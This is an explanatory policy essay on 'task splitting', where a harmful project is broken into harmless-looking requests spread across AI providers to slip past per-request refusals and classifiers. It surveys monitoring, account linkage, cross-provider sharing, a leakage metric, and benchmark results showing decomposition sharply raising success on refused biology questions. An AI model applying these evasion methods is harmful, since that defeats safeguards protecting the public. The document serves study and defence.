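# Harmful capability assembled from harmless requests to several AI providers

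## How harmless requests can add up to a harmful capability

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called *providers*. They try to refuse requests that would help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network. A person who wants that kind of help can instead divide the task into smaller requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. This is called *task splitting*, or decomposition in technical papers. If the requests go to several providers, no company receives the whole set, and each may have answered only questions that a student or an engineer could ordinarily ask. This has raised the question of whether companies or governments should watch for such combinations across providers.

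People could piece together secrets from harmless answers long before AI. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether two companies are about to merge, which neither would reveal if asked directly. The outsider phones the first company's receptionist and learns that the chief executive will spend Thursday in the city where the second company has its head office. Someone in the second company's investor office mentions that the annual investor day has moved to the autumn. A friend in the first company's legal department complains that nobody there may take leave in the last week of June. Each answer is true and seems unimportant, but together they let the outsider make a good guess about the merger. In American secrecy disputes, this reasoning is called the mosaic theory. The receptionist could not have known the outsider's purpose from one question about Thursday.

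### How providers screen requests now

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two days earlier, it published *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice that describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and later detection work that can lead to action against a user.

The company first trains the model on many examples of requests it should decline, some artificial and some from real use, until it declines new ones of the same kind. On the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of severe prompts and 97.0 per cent of "dual-use" prompts, which could serve good or bad ends. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8 per cent of benign prompts.

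Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check the user's request and the model's answer in real time. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one flags anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower one identifies what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic takes a less restrictive approach with its model Fable 5. When a biology classifier is triggered, a less capable model answers the request instead, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

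Account review is slower. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may run further automated checks and sometimes have human reviewers examine it. The company can then tighten the filters for that account, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban them.

A *per-request safeguard* is a trained refusal or a classifier that judges each request without regard to earlier ones. Even an excellent one can fail against task splitting, because the harmful purpose lies in how the requests relate to each other, and the safeguard examines only one at a time.

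A provider could make its filter stricter, and Anthropic has tried something close to that. It launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. The block included what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company believes are probably benign but blocks anyway. A filter that broad will catch many fragments of a harmful biology project, but also many homework questions. More than 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions triggered no switch to the weaker model, according to a company figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, so most users hardly noticed the filter, but biologists did. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter and cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its own tests, but acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or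 drug development.

People with legitimate aims and people with harmful ones can send the same request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic says that whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A single request rarely includes that information, and a dishonest user can falsify it.

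### Measuring what a set of answers gives away

If every answer is permissible taken alone, it takes some other test to say that harm has occurred. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, proposed one that ignores whether any particular answer looks bad. They pick a question whose answer the provider would not want to give and ask how confident the user is in the correct answer before the exchange and how confident afterwards. The leak is

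$$\text{leak} = p_{\text{after}} \times \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer. The logarithm measures how far the user's belief has moved. The multiplier in front makes the movement count for more when the user ends up nearly sure. Without it, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would score the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold, although only the first leaves the user knowing anything much. Comparing before with after also keeps the provider from taking the blame for what the user already knew.

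The merger example shows how the leak grows over several answers. Suppose the outsider starts out thinking a merger is 1 per cent likely, the merger is real, and each of the three facts independently multiplies the odds of it by ten. The probability rises to about 9 per cent after one fact, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after all three. Using natural logarithms, one fact leaks 0.2 and the three together leak 4.1, about twenty times as much. If three different people supplied the facts, each would see a leak of only 0.2 and reasonably think that nothing had happened.

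A provider might try to cap the leak from each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that this guarantee weakens as the conversation goes on, because the limit on the total leak over *k* separate answers is *k* times the cap, plus an allowance for how the answers depend on one another. A small cap per answer therefore doesn't protect against someone who asks enough questions, unless the provider also counts the questions. They also prove that a tight cap limits what honest users can learn, most severely where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. They compare this to the history of privacy research, where stripping names from databases failed because people could match one database against another, and researchers turned to limiting the total that a set of answers could disclose.

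The measure is practical only in experiments. Glukhov and colleagues could compute it because they used multiple-choice questions with known answers and had a second AI model play the user, so they could read the user's confidence directly. A provider doesn't know what a real customer believed beforehand, or which forbidden question, if any, the customer is trying to answer. Being confident in an answer also doesn't mean being able to act on it. The formula does show that a user can learn something dangerous even when every answer was acceptable, so a company can keep careful records of whether its answers were acceptable without knowing whether the user learned anything dangerous.

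### Four widths of view

How much of a split task anybody can detect depends on how much traffic they examine together.

The narrowest review a provider can do covers *one request* and the model's answer. This is enough when the request is obviously harmful, but it gives the provider no evidence of what came before.

A model or filter that checks *one conversation* can also consider the earlier messages. This requires no stored records, because those messages are already in the model's input. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message reveals the user's intention but the whole exchange makes it clear. Once the user opens a new conversation, the check no longer covers the old one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard monitors fall short here because they treat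 each conversation in isolation.

The next width is *one account, or a group of linked accounts*. Here a provider can use *history-based monitoring*, which means judging a user's requests together over time. Brown and colleagues call this a stateful defence and describe a system that stores a user's past requests and answers and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. In one of their examples, taken from an OpenAI threat report, people seeking remote jobs under false identities had asked for help with cover letters and interview answers. These are ordinary requests, and OpenAI discovered the fraud only by looking across many sequences of them. In October 2025, Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as saying that it focuses on patterns of behaviour by threat actors rather than on isolated interactions.

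Looking for patterns across requests requires stored data, but many business customers had contracts under which the provider stored none. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' storage of requests and answers for its most capable models, on the ground that some misuse shows up only when the company analyses many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safety systems for no-storage customers judged each interaction individually. It previewed a replacement that looks for patterns across interactions while the content stays on the customer's own machines or under the customer's encryption keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two as rival approaches. They soon became more alike. Anthropic's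 *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, also offers eligible businesses storage in their own cloud accounts.

Both designs let automated systems see more while the provider's staff see less. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Under Anthropic's scheme, alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. This suits a bank with confidential files, but the provider's staff may know very little about a suspicious pattern and so would have little to tell another provider.

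Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. A business that builds its own product on a provider's model may send requests from thousands of people through one account, and OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user so that it can tell them apart. Some requests through OpenAI's developer interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, and the company says that its monitor for misbehaving AI agents cannot join those into a sequence. One person may also hold several accounts. To treat them as one history, a provider needs *account linkage*, which means establishing that two or more accounts belong to the same person or group. Without it, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a user may escape a history-based monitor by changing accounts.

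No company can see a user's activity across *several providers* from its own records alone. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI recognises that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", but it can observe only the steps that pass through its own service. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, identifies this as the shortcoming of purely internal monitoring, since a user banned by one company can move to another or use several models from the start to avoid detection. To see activity across providers, companies would need *cross-provider sharing*, the exchange of *signals* (information about suspicious accounts or patterns) directly or through a central body.

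Even a complete record from every provider would leave out textbooks, web searches, and anything the person did with an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run outside any provider's monitoring. It also would not establish what the person intended. A vaccine researcher who uses three AI services could leave much the same record as someone planning harm, and combining records across providers would include the researcher's requests too.

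### Jailbreaks and distillation

Two other kinds of misuse are often discussed alongside task splitting, but evidence about them does not automatically apply to it.

A *jailbreak* is an unusual prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce something it should have refused. Because the output is itself forbidden, a classifier that checks the model's answers may catch it. According to Glukhov and colleagues, a jailbreak either obtains the forbidden answer or does not, whereas a person who splits a task gains information gradually from answers the provider allows. A model can therefore become much harder to jailbreak without becoming any safer against splitting. History-based monitoring is useful against both, since some jailbreaks involve hundreds of attempts. A provider that reports success with it may have caught mostly those jailbreaks.

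*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer who wants to copy a competitor's model can send it very large numbers of ordinary questions, often through many accounts, and train on the replies. As with a harmful task split across several requests, each request looks harmless by itself, and the pattern is visible only across all of them. But the developer wants the model's general ability, and the requests may concern nothing dangerous even when read together. The volume of requests can also reveal distillation, while a split task may take only a handful of requests, which are hard to find among millions of similar ones.

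### Feasible, lawful, effective

Whether anyone should watch for harmful combinations of requests across providers depends first on whether it is feasible. Somebody would have to recognise that a harmless request is part of a harmful project and then establish that accounts at different companies belong to the same person, with few enough mistakes in both steps that the results are worth acting on.

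The monitoring also has to be lawful. Privacy and surveillance laws limit what a provider may store, read and hand over, and those limits can change when a government requires the monitoring or receives the results. Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell one another and what they may decide together, including whether to shut out a customer.

Whether sharing information between companies would be effective depends on *uplift*, how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available to them, and in particular on how much of that uplift comes from using several providers rather than one. If a person could do nearly as well by splitting the task within a single account, better monitoring inside each company would achieve most of what sharing could. Neither measure would stop someone who could do nearly as well with an open-weight model at home, and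 false alarms would still affect biologists and security engineers whose everyday questions look like parts of a harmful task.

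## Four views on what AI companies and governments should do

People who write about AI misuse disagree about where to stop it. Some want companies to share warnings with each other. Others want each company to watch its own customers more closely. Others want companies to leave innocent requests alone, and still others want society to guard the materials and computer systems that an attacker eventually needs. Several support more than one of these policies. Most were writing about terrorism, hacking, copied models or violent threats rather than task splitting, and some of their arguments fit split tasks better than others.

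### Pool warnings between companies

A user banned by one company can move to another, so de Mello Barreto wants a central reporting system that would alert other developers. It would be based on a US law that requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, but does not require them to look for it. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that companies may choose to look less if they must report what they find. The commentary therefore also considers requiring providers to keep certain records of what users do, much as banks keep records of transactions.

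*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) sets out a fuller plan. Rebecca Hersman is a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, and once ran the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction. She wrote in July 2026, just after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The reason was a safeguard failure that Anthropic considered narrow. Hersman says government and industry had to improvise the rules because they had no shared facts and no routine way to exchange them.

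Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where security-cleared staff from AI companies and government would exchange classified information. Companies would report suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, and what they had learned about their models' abilities. Intelligence agencies would tell companies how real groups try to obtain weapons, so the companies could design filters and tests around actual threats. She would start with biology. Companies and governments already exchange warnings about cyberattacks, but they have no established channel for warnings about biological threats.

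Her subject is weapons risk in general, but the exchange would help with one difficulty of split tasks. A company's reviewers may have no reason to care about a question on an ordinary piece of equipment. An analyst who knows that a particular group has been trying to buy that equipment could tell them why the question matters.

Hersman also argues that companies currently have good reason not to share worrying findings. Export-control law restricts the sharing of information that could help somebody build a weapon, so a company that does so could face civil or criminal penalties. A formal body with clear rules on who may receive which information would reduce that risk. To reassure companies and the public, she would bar regulators and police from using the shared material to punish anyone and keep "identifiable user logs" out of the centre.

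That last limit is good for privacy, but it makes the centre less useful against somebody who divides a task between companies, because the centre would struggle to tell two providers that they have the same customer. It could still warn every provider what a dangerous project tends to look like.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees a similar gap in knowledge. CNAS (2026) argued in March that AI companies don't understand classified threat intelligence, while the government lacks the technical expertise to understand how AI goes wrong. That commentary was about military uses of AI, which Anthropic and the Department of Defense were disputing at the time. Hersman cites another CNAS report as recommending that the government share more information with the industry.

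AI companies have argued for cooperation mostly over distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models through "new, obfuscated methods", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, lists third-party routers and unauthorised resellers among these methods. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The FDD welcomed this in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), but thought that cooperation would stay cautious until the government clarified its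 legal position.

A reseller that hides who is asking would make a split task harder to detect too. But AI companies have a commercial reason to warn each other about distillation, because it costs them money. Someone who sends each company a few harmless questions costs them nothing until something terrible happens, so the companies' willingness to cooperate on distillation is weak evidence that they would cooperate on split tasks.

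### Watch whole accounts and verify risky users

A provider can do a good deal about misuse without sharing information with its rivals, because an account's history contains much more evidence than any one request. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. An account may have sent hundreds of queries, which investigators have time to study, and sometimes an attack that has already happened shows what the queries were for. Narayanan and Kapoor called detecting misuse after the event "a far easier technical problem" than making the model itself safe. They also thought the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter some people. The history-based monitor of Brown and colleagues is designed to detect misuse earlier, while the requests are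 still coming in.

Companies already do some of this work. OpenAI disclosed that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews their conversations and may refer them to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the hostile reaction to this policy. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on the misuse it had detected on its own service. Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026) reproduces highlights from it, including password theft, break-ins to cloud services, propaganda and surveillance. AI agents did more and more of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the important results.

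Somebody who hands over that much of an operation to an agent leaves a long record with one provider, which is encouraging for this approach. But according to the same report, some of the surveillance systems kept running locally after the operators lost access to the model, so by the time a provider has enough history to be confident, the user may already have what they wanted.

A user's history does not establish what they intend, so supporters of this approach add a check on who the user is. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of what developers do, names monitoring and access control as the two safeguards that apply when a company deploys a model. Access control means limiting who can use the riskiest abilities. For example, Hersman recounts that Anthropic held back the release of Mythos because it found the model's hacking potential too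 dangerous, and gave cyber defenders controlled access under a scheme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's vetted-access programme serves a similar purpose.

Verification should help especially with split tasks. A laboratory whose identity the provider has confirmed can ask its full question openly, so it has no need to split it up. As more legitimate specialists enrol, it becomes more reasonable to examine an unverified account that approaches the same subject piece by piece. That pattern would justify only a closer look, since students and hobbyists also learn piece by piece.

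Some security researchers want companies to monitor the use of AI models but restrict it as little as possible. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that companies should make their best cybersecurity models widely available while monitoring use, detecting abuse and responding quickly. He reasons that defenders far outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it. He also doubts that attackers will rely much on services where dedicated teams watch for and block them, especially when they can strip the safety training from open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

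If Saxe is right, monitoring works mainly by driving serious attackers elsewhere. This keeps a provider's own service free of serious misuse and denies attackers the newest models for a few months, but it does little to limit what they achieve with older ones.

The evidence on how well monitoring works is still poor. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anybody to judge. They wanted every company that hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Anthropic's report has since described many people the company caught, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many it missed. People who spread a task thinly across several companies are especially likely to be missed. Supporters of this approach can admit that and still doubt that many people would take so much trouble when using one company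 is easier.

### Leave innocent requests alone

Civil-liberties groups worry about the record that this monitoring creates. *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, lists questions that people might ask a chatbot and nobody else, such as how to get abortion pills, stay safe at a protest, or escape an abusive relationship. People may stop asking such questions if they fear that somebody will read them.

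EFF writes about government demands for chat records and does not discuss whether companies should check their own traffic, but one of its examples is close to the problem of split tasks. Police have used "keyword" warrants to make search companies identify everyone who typed a particular phrase. Unlike an ordinary warrant, which starts with a suspect, a keyword warrant uses the phrase to find one. A search for people whose harmless questions might fit together would also start with words, but much more ordinary ones. EFF adds that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually demand it. A shared database of suspicions about AI users would be an obvious target for such demands.

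In Canada, by contrast, ministers began to discuss regulating chatbots after a mass shooting, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. The 18-year-old attacker had sent ChatGPT messages in June 2025 that OpenAI did not report to the police until the following February, after she had shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The police already knew about her mental-health crises and about guns in the home, whereas OpenAI had only the chat. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), argues against a legal duty to report because companies would protect themselves by reporting anything doubtful, and the police would have to find the missing context for every report. Geist (2026) recalls that critics made much the same objection to a Canadian proposal on social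 media in 2021, fearing that companies would report too much and that surveillance of lawful speech would grow.

These disputes concern messages that at least sound alarming. The objection is stronger for a split task, because there may be nothing alarming to read. OpenAI's reviewers could judge whether the messages from Tumbler Ridge amounted to a threat. A reviewer of one part of a split task sees a chemistry question and has to consider what else the same person may have asked another company. Most people who sent that question will have had an ordinary reason. On this view, a person who has asked for nothing forbidden owes nobody an explanation, even if a stranger could misuse the same answer.

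US law is unsettled on what companies must report to the police. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) that she expected more lawsuits over the question. Meanwhile, companies are deciding for themselves what to report. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who faced a felony charge in October after telling Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about violent ideas.

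Some groups want legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer and children's organisations have drafted a model chatbot law that would, among other things, limit the use of chat content to profile users. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it, according to EPIC. The draft is largely about injuries to users and targeted advertising. But a monitor that tracks a person's chat history also builds something like a profile, so any legislature that adopted such a rule would have to decide how far it covered security work.

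Other critics distrust cooperation between the largest AI companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao discuss plans to slow AI development and call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. A shared list of suspect customers raises a related worry, since a few companies could together shut someone out of the best models, possibly by mistake and with no way to appeal.

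Unlike some other public-interest groups, the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC supports reporting. It points out that banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering and that health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. It argues that no institution should set its own reporting standards when public safety is at risk. De Mello Barreto proposes a compromise in which automated systems would scan only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would not pass on unflagged conversations in bulk, and the police could not use the data for anything else.

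Under the civil-liberties position, companies would leave innocent requests alone, so something else would have to stop the rare person who is combining them into something harmful. Supporters of the position do not always acknowledge this drawback.

### Guard the materials and the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defence should be something else anyway. In their 2024 essay, they mainly argue that an AI model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, is much like any other email. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A company could be sure of preventing such emails only if its model refused to write any emails.

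The essay makes the same argument about biology. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Much of the information is already on the internet, and the harder parts are getting the materials, working with them safely and spreading the result. The essay therefore recommends defences at the points where an attacker has to act, like the email scanners and lists of malicious websites already used against phishing.

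*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes an attack that closely resembles task splitting. The attack has several steps, none of them malicious in itself. The harm comes from how the attacker combines them, and only the attacker's own software contains that information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model could better judge a user's intentions if it had extensive access to the user's personal information. But that access would break a basic rule of computer security, which is to give a system no more access than it needs, and it would create a new store of private data that somebody could steal. The same objection would apply to a body that gathered information on the customers of several AI companies.

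In 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was not a normal technology. As they understand Thompson, AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may sell. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have been expensive and have at times involved military confrontation, but they were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open-weight models and easy access to commercial ones keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier. They argue that if restrictions can gain only months, governments should hurry to use that time to make society harder to harm.

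For biology they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and taking account of what trusted experts find when they look for gaps in these defences. Such measures suit split tasks because a supplier that checks its customers doesn't need to know whether a buyer learned what to order from one AI company, from five, from an open-weight model or from a textbook. Nobody has to link accounts, and people who only ask questions keep their privacy.

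For cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helping defenders find and repair weaknesses first. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. The two concede that the early years of internet attacks were rough and that this transition may be too, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They consider schemes such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient on their own.

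The technology blog Educated Guesswork argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical because they can turn to open-weight models, so policy should concentrate on the consequences of misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about a hundred others called for a rapid improvement in cyber defence before AI-powered attacks become more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*).

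Hersman notes that by 2025 AI models were outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on a large benchmark, though she adds that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The result still makes the 2024 claim that models mostly repeat what is already on the internet look outdated. If AI now supplies some of the expertise that people used to lack, the checks on materials have to stop more people than before.

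The argument also seems to work better for biology than for hacking. A biological attacker has to obtain physical materials at some point, often from a seller who can ask questions, while a hacker may never deal with anyone who can refuse. Anthropic's misuse report shows AI agents also helping with the last step of a hack, the break-in itself. And a hospital with old software cannot fix everything, even after a warning.

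Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments may not build better defences. Doing so requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US government's record so far as underwhelming. Restricting an AI company, by contrast, takes only an order from the executive. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but somebody more pessimistic could see it as a reason to keep watching AI users until policymaking improves.

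Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes case-by-case judgement rather than a general rule. Narayanan and Kapoor credit protections in the model with deterring casual misuse, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on them against determined attackers.

### What divides them

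Much of the disagreement is about how much splitting a task adds to what a person could do anyway. Saxe, Narayanan and Kapoor expect open-weight models to catch up within months, so they see little lasting benefit in policing the leading companies. Hersman expects the frontier models to keep crossing new danger thresholds, which would make even a few months' delay valuable. They could agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about its importance, which depends on whether the newest models can do something dangerous that last spring's could not. The case for pooling warnings also assumes that people gain a good deal by using several companies instead of one.

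It also matters whether anyone can name the dangerous combinations in advance, because De Mello Barreto's compromise depends on a short, specific list of warning signs. With such a list, most people's questions would never come under suspicion, and the civil-liberties objection would be weaker. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a weapon-maker's questions are mostly general biology, the list will either miss those questions or also flag many biology students and researchers. A very precise list would carry another danger, since anyone who obtained it would learn which facts to collect.

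Even with a perfect list, the companies would have to link the separate requests to one person. The pooling plans conflict with their own safeguards, because the details that would let two companies recognise a shared customer are the ones Hersman wants to keep out of her centre. Identity checks would make the linking easier, but only for people who agree to them, and someone with a harmful plan has a strong reason to refuse.

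The legal question is partly *what the law permits* and partly what it should permit. Companies have considerable freedom to monitor their own services, but their legal position is less clear when they share information with competitors or monitor at the government's request. Hersman wants new legal protections to make sharing easier. EFF wants the existing warrant requirement applied strictly to chats, and would presumably see some of those protections as a way around it.

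Finally, they disagree about *whether sharing works*. CIGI expects that a duty to report would overwhelm the police with ambiguous messages. CIPPIC and de Mello Barreto point to banking, where reporting is a normal part of the business. A 1970 law requires American banks to report certain transactions, so both predictions can be checked against more than fifty years of experience.

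## How much splitting a task helps, and how much of that depends on using several providers

Pooling warnings between AI companies can stop a split task only if the person gains something by using more than one company. Researchers have tested how much people gain by splitting tasks, and companies have described customers who used several AI services, but neither kind of evidence directly measures how much using several companies adds.

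### Four chances of success

A person with a harmful project has some chance of finishing it *unaided*, using textbooks, web searches and their own skill. An *open-weight model* on their own computer may raise that chance, access to *one provider* may raise it further, and access to *several providers* may raise it further still. Each step adds a resource without removing any, so the chance cannot fall.

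Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 5 per cent unaided, 15 per cent with an open-weight model, 25 per cent with one provider as well, and 35 per cent with several. If the companies exchanged signals perfectly, several providers would be no more use to this person than one. The chance would fall from 35 to 25 per cent and stop there, because the person could still do everything that one provider allows. In general,

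$$\text{value of sharing} \le P_{\text{several providers}} - P_{\text{one provider}}$$

where *P* is the chance of finishing the project.

The 25 per cent figure assumes that the provider judges all of the person's requests together. If it cannot tell that five accounts belong to one customer, the customer can split the task among them without going to another company. The chance of success with one provider might then be 33 per cent, and perfect information sharing between providers would lower the chance of success by two percentage points instead of ten. The provider would do better to get better at linking its own accounts first. The gap between using one provider and using several might not close completely, because companies refuse different requests and their models have different strengths.

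By contrast, better monitoring inside each company makes sharing more valuable. If better monitoring cut the chance of success with one provider to 18 per cent, a determined person would have more reason to turn to other providers, and sharing could be worth up to 17 percentage points.

This limit applies to signals about particular customers. A general warning, such as Hersman's proposed briefings on how real groups try to obtain weapons, could also help a provider catch someone who uses only that provider.

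### An experiment with one provider at a time

The benchmark that Brown and colleagues built to test history-based monitoring also measures how much splitting a task helps. They needed questions that a strong commercial model would refuse, that a weak open-weight model would get wrong, and that a strong model could answer if it did not refuse. Most existing tests did not meet all three requirements. For example, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in a leading test of hazardous knowledge without refusing.

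Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from that set to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. In their main account, 4,042 of 4,800 candidates passed the agreement test, 1,227 of those also passed the refusal test, and fifty biology questions passed every test. An appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 candidates in total, so the exact pass rate is unclear, but it was about 1 per cent.

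A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, then played the person with harmful intentions. It could send a commercial model up to twelve requests per question and had to work out the final answer itself. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly when the commercial model received the whole question and when it received only harmless-looking parts. For most models, the results for split questions come from the more successful of two ways of splitting.

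| Commercial model | Whole question | Parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 |

Splitting helped most with models that refused most of the questions when asked them whole, and hardly helped with o3-mini, which answered most of them whole. Splitting beat jailbreaks most clearly on GPT-5, where the best jailbreak reached 18.7 per cent.

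These differences exaggerate what the person gains, however. Refusals count as wrong answers, so GPT-5 scored only 1.3 per cent, whereas guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25 per cent. Compared with guessing, splitting with GPT-5 added about 25 points, not 49. Brown and colleagues define uplift similarly, as the score with the commercial model minus the weak model's score on its own, which was close to guessing.

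The gain on cybersecurity questions was smaller. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer refusals, since splitting a question helps less when a model will answer it directly. They also found that splitting lowered the score when a model would answer whole questions. Splitting loses information, so it helps only when refusals are the main obstacle.

An earlier experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired a commercial model with an open-weight one. The pair succeeded at a harmful coding task 43 per cent of the time, while each model alone succeeded about 3 per cent of the time or less.

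In both studies, the person had one provider's model and an open-weight model. The results are therefore evidence about the benefit of adding one provider's model to an open-weight model, but not about the benefit of adding more providers. If anything, they suggest that a person facing only per-request safeguards has little need for a second provider, since they could easily send all twelve requests from one account. But GPT-5 answered only 48.3 per cent of the parts it received. Another provider's model might have answered some of the rest, which could have raised the score, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

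The benchmark has other weaknesses as a guide to real danger. It contains only questions that weak models fail and safe models refuse, so it can't show much about what share of a real project such questions make up. The answers marked correct are those that three AI models agreed on. Choosing an option is also much easier than growing a virus. If the fifty questions are treated as a sample of a larger subject, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Qwen2.5-7B is also a poor stand-in for a person, who may know much more or be unable to use a correct answer. Brown and colleagues did get similar gains when they replaced Qwen with stronger open-weight models, which makes it less likely that the result depended on one weak partner.

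### People caught using several providers

Brown and colleagues open their paper with an example that involves only one AI provider. In January 2025, a man detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and the legality of fireworks, among other things, but not how to build a bomb.

Some people do use several companies' services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described this as increasingly common among the people OpenAI banned. It gave three examples. An influence operation that probably originated in Russia used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for work on phishing and malware and to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead. OpenAI also linked an influence operation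 that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to someone whose activity OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took this as a sign that the operators were using both services. They may instead have moved to Anthropic after OpenAI banned them, in which case warning Anthropic early might have kept them out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more elaborate cases. In one, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote the characters' messages, another company's model suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image model made profile pictures. No single exchange with Claude revealed the fraud. But the studio seems to have picked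 each model for a job it did well. Claude alone handled about 2.36 million messages, so Anthropic had plenty of evidence without seeing how the studio used the other models.

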